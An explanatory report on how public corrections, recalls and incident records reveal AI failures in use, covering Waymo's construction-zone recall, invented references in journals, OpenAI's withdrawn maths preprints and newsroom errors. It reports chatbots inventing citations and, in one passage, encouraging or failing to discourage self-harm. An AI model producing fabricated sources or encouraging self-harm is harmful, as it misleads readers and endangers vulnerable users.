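# Public corrections, retractions, recalls and incident reports as evidence of AI failures in use

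## What a public correction shows about a failed AI system

A public correction is any public act that admits or repairs an error, such as a publisher withdrawing a paper, a carmaker recalling its vehicles, or a software company pulling a faulty version of its product. When an AI system caused the error, the correction is often the only evidence of the failure that outsiders see. Researchers have begun to collect and count these corrections, hoping to learn how often AI systems fail in use. How much the counts can show depends on how failures come to be recorded.

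One example is the recall in the summer of 2026 by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo gave this chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The company said its software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it. On 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owns the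 whole fleet and sent out new software, so no car went back to a workshop. The software had reached every driverless car by 29 June.

### The kinds of record

This one fault left at least three public traces. Waymo suspended its freeway service in May, as the San Francisco news site SFist (2026) reported on the 22nd. The recall followed in June. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which volunteers contribute mainly news articles, also lists the fault as *Incident 1547*. Adding up suspensions, recalls and database entries would count the same fault three times, so it helps to count each kind of record separately.

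| Record | What it is | Who issues it | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratum | A notice that corrects part of a published work and leaves the rest standing | The publisher or editor | Generally no |
| Retraction | A notice that readers should no longer rely on a published work | The publisher | Generally no |
| Recall | The removal or repair of a product already in use, including by software update, which a regulator records | Usually the manufacturer | Yes for vehicle safety defects in the US; rules differ by product |
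| Rollback | The withdrawal of a model version or feature | The provider | Usually no, and the provider need not announce it |
| Incident report | A record that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm | A company that files with an authority, or the contributors to a database | Only for some systems and the gravest harms |

Editors choose between an erratum and a retraction by asking whether the main findings still hold. Under JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, a correction may be enough when only a small part of an article is flawed. An editor who cannot yet decide may publish an expression of concern to warn readers that a question is open. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, sets no deadline for the decision. It recommends an expression of concern if the inquiry will take several months, according to Retraction Watch's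 *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

Vehicle recalls have a firmer legal basis. In its letter acknowledging the Waymo recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the company would conduct it "pursuant to Federal law" and that the agency was making the details public. But a legal duty to report does not always produce a public record. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, as does California's SB 53 for a handful of companies that train the most capable models. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reports go to the authorities and that neither law requires anyone to publish them.

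There is also no agreement on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs its own database, reserves the word "incident" for events that led to harm. A robotaxi that speeds through a work zone without hitting anyone is therefore an incident in the first database and at most a "hazard" in the second. Health regulators use another category, the adverse event report, which covers any death, injury or malfunction that may involve a medical device.

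### Why an overseer would want these records

Tests of AI systems before release tend to catch the failures that testers thought to look for. Sidhu and colleagues list some that tests are likely to miss: behaviour that emerges only in operation, deliberate attacks, and unplanned uses. The fault that Waymo described is of this kind. Giving priority to avoiding a hazard ahead is sensible on an open freeway, but it became dangerous when construction changed the road layout. Testers could have simulated that layout, but only if they had thought of it.

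Monitoring by the company after release helps, but only to a degree. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Regulators, hospitals and journalists usually have no access to a company's monitoring data, so public corrections are much of the evidence available to them. Corrections also tend to be stronger evidence than complaints and rumours. An incident report may rest on an allegation, but a company that recalls a product has normally admitted, against its own interest, that something was wrong with it.

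Mengesha and colleagues note that systematic incident monitoring helped make aviation, nuclear power and drugs safer. Most AI systems have no comparable reporting system, so the public record is a much patchier sample of their failures.

### Five stages between a failure and a count

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel. The description works for other public records too. A failure has to pass five stages before it adds one to anybody's count: someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it, discloses it, and captures it in the count. (They list a sixth filter, whether the report fits the database's definition. It can sit inside capture, since whoever keeps the count applies both.)

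A car driving among traffic cones is easy to notice, but a credit-scoring model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes is hard to detect because each applicant sees only their own refusal. Companies that invest more in detection also find more violations, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems that act on their own. A careful company can therefore appear to have more violations than a careless one.

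A public correction can confirm an error without showing whether AI caused it. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its own editors that contained multiple fake references. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it after the editors could not explain how the references had got there. Chatbots are known for inventing references, but without an explanation, nobody can count this retraction as an AI failure, or exclude it, with much confidence.

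Next, someone has to make a record that survives. Sidhu and colleagues think this is a particular problem with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent's memory may not keep enough detail for an investigator to trace what happened, and the company that deploys the agent may not be able to see all of a user's inputs.

A failure becomes public only if the record of it reaches someone willing to report it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its "counts track who publishes". One independent research site supplied more of its entries than any other source, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often than others.

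Which failures get recorded depends on where a database's compilers look. Incident databases rely on news coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, acknowledges in its own data. Compilers also decide what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database made a single entry for thirteen robotaxis that entered construction zones on three separate days in two states, though three or thirteen entries would also have been defensible. For much the same reason, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, says its figures should be read as counts of reported incidents, not of distinct failures.

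### The arithmetic of a recorded count

Multiplying everything together gives the number of records to expect:

recorded count = exposure × failure rate × P(detected) × P(attributed to AI) × P(recorded) × P(disclosed) × P(captured)

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven, patients scanned or conversations held. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Each probability applies only to failures that got through the stage before it, so the formula does not assume that the stages are independent. The product of the five probabilities is the reporting rate, the share of real failures that reach the public record.

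Suppose people use a system one million times and it fails 1,000 times. If people detect half of those failures and attribute half of the detected ones to AI, 250 remain. If 40% of those leave a record that survives, 100 remain. If 20% of those are disclosed, and half of the disclosed failures are captured, 10 of the original 1,000 are left, a reporting rate of 1%.

If the disclosure probability then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, perhaps because a new law protects whistleblowers, the count rises from 10 to 20 even though the system is as safe as before. Doubling the system's use or its failure rate would have had the same effect. If the failure rate halved in the same year that the disclosure probability doubled, the count would stay at 10 despite the improvement.

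Published incident totals can rise even if AI systems fail less often per use, because the totals also depend on how much the systems are used and what share of failures is reported. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes yearly figures from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It interprets the rise as a sign that deployment is growing faster than safety work. That may be true, but the figures cannot establish it. The count grew by a factor of about 2.4 from 2023 to 2025. If use multiplied by the reporting rate grew by more than that, AI systems failed less often per use in 2025 than in 2023.

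Chatbot failures in conversations about self-harm may have become more numerous even as the failure rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate per conversation fell by almost half. Meanwhile, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but the number of failures clearly can rise while the rate falls.

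Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods, so a low reporting rate does not distort a trend if the rate stays constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two effects that change the rate. Public excitement about AI brings in more reports just as use is growing, and later, as AI becomes routine, a single failure stops being news. According to the paper, the second effect probably dominates, which would make the counts too low by a growing margin. Statistical methods can correct part of this, given outside data on exposure and delay.

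The reporting rate also differs between kinds of failure at any one time, so the record distorts the mix of failures as well as the total. If a sudden, photogenic kind of failure and a slow, diffuse kind each occur 1,000 times, with reporting rates of 10% and 0.1%, the record will show 100 cases of the first and one of the second. An overseer who set priorities from that record would ignore half of the failures.

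### Five dates and the delays between them

A count also leaves out how long each fault lasted, because a fault that a company finds in a day and one that runs for two years each produce one record. Five dates capture most of the difference.

| Date | Meaning | Waymo's freeway fault |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The system or feature becomes available for real use | November 2025 |
| First failure | The earliest failure that anyone has identified | 11 April 2026 |
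| Detection | Someone recognises the failure | 20 April 2026 at the latest |
| Public notice | The responsible organisation or a regulator first makes the failure public | By 22 May (suspension) or 18 June (recall) |
| Remedy | The organisation completes its fix | 29 June 2026 |

The detection delay runs from the first failure to its detection. For Waymo it was at most nine days, since the company's Field Safety Committee began its review on 20 April. The disclosure delay runs from detection to public notice. It was 32 days if the notice is the news of the suspension, and 59 days if it is CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, dated 18 June. The remedy delay, from detection to the completed fix, was 70 days. About five months passed between release and the first known failure.

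Each of these dates is less certain than it looks in a table. Waymo's recall form lists production dates for the affected system going back to March 2022, but the public could not take freeway rides until late 2025, so the relevant release date is that of the feature that failed. The "first failure" is only the first known one, and if earlier cars entered work zones unnoticed, the true detection delay was longer. Databases typically log an incident under the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Official forms can be ambiguous too. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template includes an "end date" without defining it, so one company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

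A public notice can come before or after the remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo announced a separate recall over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand, two weeks after it had finished the software update for that recall.

A remedy date also records the organisation's own claim, which can be wrong. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight further incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. California then barred the company from the state's freeways. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed-lane problem before it had finished a remedy.

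### Finders and announcers

The organisation that announces a failure is often not the one that first recognised it. Waymo announced the June recall through NHTSA, but did not state in its filing whether its own monitoring, the police or a passenger had raised the alarm. SFist reported that a rider, Elliot Slade, posted on 19 May that his Waymo had sped through cones and around trucks in a closed section of freeway while police gave chase. His ride was probably one of the seven from the previous day, and Waymo's safety committee met on the day he posted. In an earlier recall over school buses, Waymo did identify the source. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, it credited "field monitoring" with finding a car that had moved off before a bus retracted its stop arm.

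An overseer needs to know who found a failure to judge which safeguard worked. If a company's own monitoring finds most of its failures, detection should hold up when the press loses interest. If passengers, readers and reporters find them, the count will rise and fall with public attention and will mostly omit failures that nobody outside the company can see. The wrong party can easily get credit for finding a failure, as the fake references in the education journal show. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) described them in September, while the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was still investigating. Because Taylor & Francis issued the retraction, a tally of retractions by publisher would credit it with catching errors that were already public.

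## Retractions and corrections of research papers

An invented reference is one of the few AI errors that outsiders can check for themselves, by looking up the cited work in library databases. Researchers have checked millions of papers this way. In biomedicine, they found that journals had corrected about one in sixty of the affected papers as of early 2026. Retractions therefore greatly undercount this kind of failure, partly because of how journals handle complaints.

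### From complaint to notice

A retraction often starts with a reader who writes to the journal or posts a comment on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, often anonymously. Some of these readers look for faulty papers in their spare time. The editor assesses the complaint and asks the authors for an explanation and, where relevant, their data. If misconduct looks possible, the editor usually asks the authors' university to investigate, since a journal has no power to inspect a laboratory's files or interview its staff. That inquiry can take months or years. The editor then chooses between a correction, an expression of concern, a retraction and no action, and the publisher issues any notice. Under COPE's guidelines, a retraction notice should be free to read, link to the paper, and state who is retracting the work and why.

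Editors can check references without a university's help, so these cases can move faster. In September 2025 the US journal *PNAS* published a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. Li and Mei (2026), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, an article in Chinese, describe what followed. The editorial office noticed citations it could not verify. The authors admitted using Microsoft Copilot to format references from PubMed IDs (record numbers in a US database of medical literature) without checking the output. Most of the dozen or so references did not exist in any public database. The authors had also generated a figure with AI, against the journal's rules. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026, 280 days after publication.

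The authors may well have started from real papers, since they had the ID numbers. But an ID number contains no information about a paper's title or authors, so a chatbot that doesn't look up the record can only write something that resembles a reference. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, thinks almost all invented references come from general-purpose chatbots that compose citations from patterns in their training data.

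After the notice appears, the case may enter the Retraction Watch database, the largest public collection of retractions. The Retraction Watch blog built the database, and Crossref, the non-profit that registers identifiers for papers, now distributes it for free. The database's staff assign each retraction one or more reasons from a fixed list. The reason closest to an AI failure is "computer-aided content or computer-generated content", which covers both chatbot output and the output of random-text programs that people used to produce nonsense papers long before ChatGPT. Invented references may also appear under a broader reason for problems with referencing, alongside plagiarised or irrelevant citations. An analyst who wants only AI failures therefore has to read the notices themselves.

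### Three groups that share a label

Studies and news reports often use "AI-related retraction" for three quite different groups of papers.

Journals have retracted many papers about AI for ordinary misconduct. If researchers faked the data in a machine-learning paper or arranged their own peer review, its retraction is not evidence that an AI system failed in use.

Other papers contain machine-written text that the authors did not disclose. In August 2023 the journal *Physica Scripta* published a paper that included the words "Regenerate response", then the label of a ChatGPT button. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who searches for such phrases, reported it on PubPeer. The authors confirmed that they had used ChatGPT, and the publisher decided to retract the paper because they had not declared it. Retraction Watch keeps a public list of papers and peer reviews with similar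 signs. These signs are evidence that somebody used an AI system and did not read its output carefully, but they are fairly weak evidence of an AI failure, because the surrounding text may be correct.

Papers with invented references are the clearest evidence of AI failures in use, because the system produced something false and the authors relied on it. But some non-existent references have other causes. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes one that looked like a chatbot's invention but appeared in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a human mistake can get an entry and then spread.

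### How few affected papers the journals correct

The figure of one in sixty comes from an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues screened about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of checking tools, reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *Is AI Causing a Crisis in Biomedical Research?*, that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers when his team checked. That leaves about 45 papers that had been corrected or retracted.

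Few other kinds of AI failure allow such a direct estimate of the reporting rate, which here is 1.6%, or about one corrected paper for every 60 affected. The rate could rise, since some of the papers were only weeks old and journals may still act on them. But the audit must have missed some fabrications, which would make the true rate lower. Topaz put the accuracy of the screening at 91%, so some of the flagged references may be genuine, but far too few to change the estimate much.

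Even extreme cases went uncorrected. Topaz described a 2025 paper in a cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references that his team checked were fabricated. He also found the same two names on 11 papers on unrelated subjects, published in one journal within a year, with 15 fake references in total. He said that such papers stay in the literature without a warning and that other authors continue to cite them. Clinical guidelines often rely on review articles, which had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers.

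A second large audit produced a much higher total. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The two teams measured different things. Topaz and colleagues counted references that they judged to be fabricated, in biomedicine only. Zhao and colleagues looked for references whose titles matched nothing in the major databases, and counted only the increase over the rate before chatbots came into use.

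Subtracting the earlier rate accounts for the older errors that Tay described, at least in the total, but it cannot show which references a chatbot invented. The estimate is therefore useful for following the problem over time and less useful to an editor deciding about one paper. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in fields that took up AI quickly and in manuscripts with the linguistic marks of AI-assisted writing, which supports the view that chatbots caused most of the increase. Topaz was more cautious about the cause. His study established that the problem exists, he said, and businesses that sell ready-made papers probably contributed to it.

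### How long retraction takes

The typical time that AI errors survive in print has been cited as 550 days. *The Long Tail of AI Errors* (D'souza, 2026) gives this figure as the median time to retraction in an analysis of 764 papers. The article appeared on the site of Enago, which sells reference checks to researchers. It describes the sample inconsistently, first as retracted "AI-related papers", which suggests papers about AI, and later as papers "specifically flagged for AI-related issues", which suggests papers written with AI.

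The *Lancet* audit gives some reason to prefer the first reading. If journals had corrected or retracted only about 45 of the biomedical papers with fabricated references by early 2026, 764 retractions for that reason seems too many, even allowing for other fields. The sample probably consists largely of papers about AI, many of them retracted for ordinary misconduct. In that case, the 550 days would measure how slowly journals deal with fraud in a popular subject. D'souza also cautions that slow retraction is a much older problem and that the figure is not evidence that AI created it.

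Individual cases with invented references were handled faster. The table lists three of them, all described by Li and Mei, alongside a set of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026.

| Work | Published | Withdrawn | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary in *PNAS* | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 280 days |
| Study of falling fertility in Hong Kong | October 2025 | 15 December 2025 | About two months |
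| Paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* | September 2025 | 28 May 2026 | About eight months |
| Three OpenAI manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | Less than a day |

The three journal cases cannot show that journals have become quicker to retract papers. Li and Mei wrote in August 2026, so any paper from September 2025 that a journal had retracted by then had lasted less than a year. Slower retractions of papers from the same month had not happened yet. Any median that covers only retracted papers is biased toward short times in this way, and the bias is worst for recent problems.

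The interval from publication to retraction also combines the time taken to detect the error with the time taken to disclose it. Better checking tools would shorten a 550-day interval if nobody noticed the error for the first 500 days, but not if the editor knew after 50 days and spent the rest on correspondence. In the Hong Kong case, the senior author asked the journal to retract, according to the University of Hong Kong, so there was little to dispute once the error was found.

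### Who finds invented references

Editors sometimes catch fabricated references before publication, and there is then usually no public record of the error. Topaz began his audit after this happened to him. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every citation, because he knew that chatbots invent things. The journal's editor still queried one reference, which turned out to be a fake that the chatbot had added without Topaz noticing. The failure is known outside the journal only because Topaz described it.

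Some publishers now use automated tools to check references. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that they already did this and had not found an invented reference in any paper they had published. Journals that screen well will have fewer papers with invented references to retract. Journals that never check will also retract few, so, other things being equal, an overseer could not tell the two apart by their number of retractions.

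Outside groups find many of the rest. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found more than 50 invented references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Academic teams have searched their own fields. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the literature on computing education, software flagged 464 suspicious references, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 30 were invented.

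The other 434 show why people need to check the software's results. Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem of his project. With 125 million references, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 125,000 wrong accusations, about 30 times the number of fabrications his team reported. His team used a language model for a first pass, then had people check its results. A journal that acts on such lists has to repeat part of that work for each paper, which may explain some of the delay.

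### Whether the problem is growing

The counts up to early 2026 all rise. The biomedical audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025, and one of every 277 in the first weeks of 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that confirmed cases at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Tay cites a study of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented citation. Almost all were from 2025, and half were from the most recent conference studied.

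In late November 2026, Retraction Watch headed its weekly reading list, *Weekend reads* (2026), with the suggestion that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The counts above cannot settle this, because none of them goes beyond 1 April 2026. Topaz estimated that a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so most papers published in early 2026 were submitted in 2025, and their authors used that year's chatbots. Any improvement since then would not show up in these data.

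Tests of the 2025 models gave mixed results. *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*, a *Nature* article reposted by Information for Practice, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 invented citations less often than its predecessors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, inventing 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so the number of fakes can grow even if the rate of invention stays constant. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared 36 academic-style documents from four systems and found more invalid references when the citation instructions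 were stricter. This matters for researchers because journals have strict rules about references.

All of these models have since had successors, and a chatbot that looks up its sources is much less likely to invent them. A real fall in invented references during 2026 is therefore plausible. But retractions could keep rising for years, because journals have barely started dealing with the papers already in print. An overseer who tracked retractions by the date of the notice would then see a growing problem, even though the systems were improving.

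### OpenAI's withdrawal of three manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day. One of the three concerned a question in algebraic geometry about Weil classes on abelian eightfolds. OpenAI published the notice in "history.md", a file in the same online repository as the manuscripts, and attributed all three withdrawals to a single sign error. *OpenAI Withdraws Three Mathematics Papers over a Sign Error* (2026), from the Chinese financial site JRJ, reported that the company attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. The revisions included repairs to proofs, corrected statements and one outdated citation.

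The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. As a simplified example, suppose that paper A builds an object X and has to show that a certain quantity is zero for X. The author calculates t − t = 0 and concludes that X has the required property. With the sign corrected, the sum is t + t = 2t, which is not zero unless t is, so X may not have the property. Papers B and C both begin with X. Their later steps may all be correct, but they no longer have a suitable object to start from. Their theorems could still be true, and someone might prove them another way.

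Other results in the release also depend on each other. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, a famous question about which equations an algorithm can solve, relies on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers cite the release's main result on the Riemann zeta function. One fault in a much-used paper could therefore cause a series of withdrawals. OpenAI withdrew 0.4% of the papers in the release, which amounts to one correction when counted by fault.

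The 0.4% is also a poor estimate of the share of faulty papers, because readers had had only a day to find errors. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. Errors are more likely in the other results, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Leech and colleagues regard three withdrawals and 14 repairs as normal for frontier mathematics.

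OpenAI could act within a day because it was author, publisher and archive, and did not have to wait for a university. Nobody's career depended on who was to blame. A sign error is also easy to confirm once pointed out, and there was no doubt that an AI system had made this one. But the arrangement protects outsiders less than a journal does, because no editor could have overruled OpenAI if it had chosen to leave the papers up.

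Quick correction also depends on people being willing to check the papers. On the day of the withdrawals, a group of professional mathematicians criticised the release and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. If many mathematicians followed that advice, outsiders would probably report fewer errors, and the papers would look more reliable than they are.

### What distorts the count

Journals may hesitate to retract a paper because a retraction takes staff time, may bring threats from the authors' lawyers, and reminds readers that the journal's checks failed. Correcting one reference takes less work, but an editor who finds a single fake has to wonder about the rest of the paper. Doing nothing is easiest, and journals did nothing about nearly all the papers in the *Lancet* audit.

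When journals act, their notices may leave out the information an analyst most needs. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by a US high-school student, stating that the student had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not checked the references. It also mentioned evidence of manipulated peer review but, as Li and Mei note, declined to give details. The retraction therefore involves both an AI failure and what may be ordinary misconduct, and how an analyst classifies the paper depends on which reason they treat as the main one.

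Mass retractions distort counts by year. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time. Over 8,000 of them came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was retracting papers from special issues with corrupted peer review. Hindawi's journals included *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*, so many of these papers were about AI. A chart of AI-related retractions by year would show a steep peak in 2023 that reflects one company's decision. Counting the papers by publication date would spread the peak over the years in which the fraud took place, but would still include only papers from publishers that had investigated.

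Some corrections are not counted because the publisher changes the online version of a paper without issuing a notice. In 2024 a group of volunteer investigators, including Cabanac, listed 131 papers that had been changed this way. Fake references are easy to correct silently, since an editor can delete or replace one line without changing the argument. OpenAI recorded its 14 revisions in a public file, but when a journal makes this kind of correction without a notice, an outsider can discover it only by comparing the current paper with an old copy.

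## Corrections in news, books, consultancy reports and court filings

Like scientific journals, newspapers, authors and consultancies sometimes correct AI errors without telling anyone. Admitting a mistake can lose them readers, sales or fees. In court, by contrast, a lawyer who discovers that the other side has cited an invented case can gain by exposing it, and the judge may then describe the error in a public decision. Text made up by a language model therefore tends to leave a fuller record in court than in print.

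### Errors in newsrooms

Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, keeps a running list of AI mistakes and scandals in the news. By 13 October 2026 the list had 32 dated entries, the earliest from January 2023. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes most of them in enough detail for a rough tally.

| Question | Result for the 32 entries |
|---|---|
| Who found the problem? | Outsiders in 15, the outlet or its own staff in 4, not stated in 13 |
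| How long did the correction take? | The details allow a rough estimate for 9; the middle value is about a month |
| Does the notice name AI? | Tobitt quotes the notice in 11; 7 name AI and 4 do not |

Only about eight entries involve a false statement that an AI tool produced and a writer then published. In one, the *New York Times* quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre, but the quotation was an AI-generated summary of his views. The entries outside this group involve fake freelancers who sold AI-written articles, chatbot text that an editor forgot to delete, AI-made pictures, and contributors who broke an outlet's rules on AI without making any known factual error.

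Tobitt identifies who found the problem in 19 entries. In 15 of them it was an outsider, and in eight of those 15 it was another news organisation. The Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss caught one error when *Harper's Bazaar* reviewed his book and got the plot wrong. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about and received a similar answer. The magazine corrected the article but ignored his questions about AI. It admitted that AI was the cause only when the broadcaster NOS asked.

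Outlets that found a problem themselves often did so because of something other than the writing. An editor at the *Mississippi Free Press* became suspicious of a columnist whose invoice carried a different name. *Wired* removed an article after its supposed author made an unusual request about payment. Neither outlet had noticed anything wrong with the writing before publication.

The tally probably overstates the role of outsiders. Press Gazette exposed several of the cases itself, and its list is unlikely to include errors that editors catch and quietly fix. At McClatchy, a US newspaper group, someone removed an AI-generated error from an article and the paper published no correction, an apparent breach of company policy, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A McClatchy executive called the change a clarification. Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, reported that Fox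 News ran a story based on an AI-generated video, updated the story without an apology and seems to have deleted it later.

Outlets seem to correct errors faster when readers can easily recognise them. The *Telegraph* left a chatbot's editing suggestion in a story on 13 May 2026, which any reader could spot, and removed it shortly afterwards. The false Poilievre quotation stood for more than two weeks, since it looked wrong only to people who knew what he had really said. *Science* magazine took about three months to learn that one of its freelancers was impersonating a real journalist. In September 2026, several Canadian outlets removed articles by an apparently AI-generated author, some of which dated from the previous year.

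The wording of notices also affects what an analyst can count. The *Guardian* removed an article by a suspected fake freelancer for "editorial standards reasons" without mentioning AI, so a search of correction notices for "AI" would miss it. A notice that does mention AI can misidentify the tool. The Danish newspaper *Politiken* attributed errors in a fact box to its tests of new AI tools that draw on its own archive, but its editor-in-chief told a trade magazine that a member of staff had used a different, open AI tool.

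A single reported error may also be one of many. After someone pointed out mistakes in one AI-written story, the technology site CNET checked all 77 stories produced with the same tool and corrected 41 of them (53%). Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive, noticed in late 2025 that two of his blog posts contained invented quotations but did not correct them. In March 2026 a reporter at the Dutch newspaper *NRC* found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 posts. These two audits are useful because they give a failure rate for a known number of articles. Most entries on the list don't show how many other articles the same writer or tool produced.

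### A book with 26 false quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on people's sense of reality, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *New York Times*, asked him for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that Mullin was convinced by the end of the afternoon that he had a story. The newspaper put it on the front page two days later. One of the book's false quotations was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said the words.

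According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the newspaper reported finding several false or misattributed quotations. Rosenbaum himself says 26 failed checking.

The detection delay was five days and the disclosure delay two, both very short compared with the journals' delays. But the book had already been through 15 months of editing, with five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum thinks his editors caught obvious errors, such as dead links, and missed those that read well. He also believes that AI tools altered some of the quotations during editing. He has a reputation to repair, but his account fits how Mullin found the problem, which was by asking where the sentence came from rather than whether it sounded right.

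After the exposure, organisers cancelled events with Rosenbaum and a podcast dropped an interview it had already recorded. He has since confirmed the wording of the Swisher quotation with her and corrected it in a new edition, but copies of the first edition still contain the error. The story made the front page largely because a book about truth contained false quotations. Newspapers would probably not have covered the same fault in a gardening book, and its errors might still be in print.

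### Deloitte's corrected report

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The government published the final report, dated 4 July 2025, that same month. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that it attributed more than a dozen invented items to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. He alerted the press, and Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* first reported the story.

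According to letters and emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law, a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references on 22 August. Two were to books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that she never wrote them. Another gave a false title for a real article by Terry Carney, which, according to the journalist, was cited to support a point that the article argues against. The department asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day.

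Deloitte apologised and described the errors as badly transcribed citations. On 2 September it told a different department, Finance, that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter dated 8 September, the employment department complained that nobody had told it this. The department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. It demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

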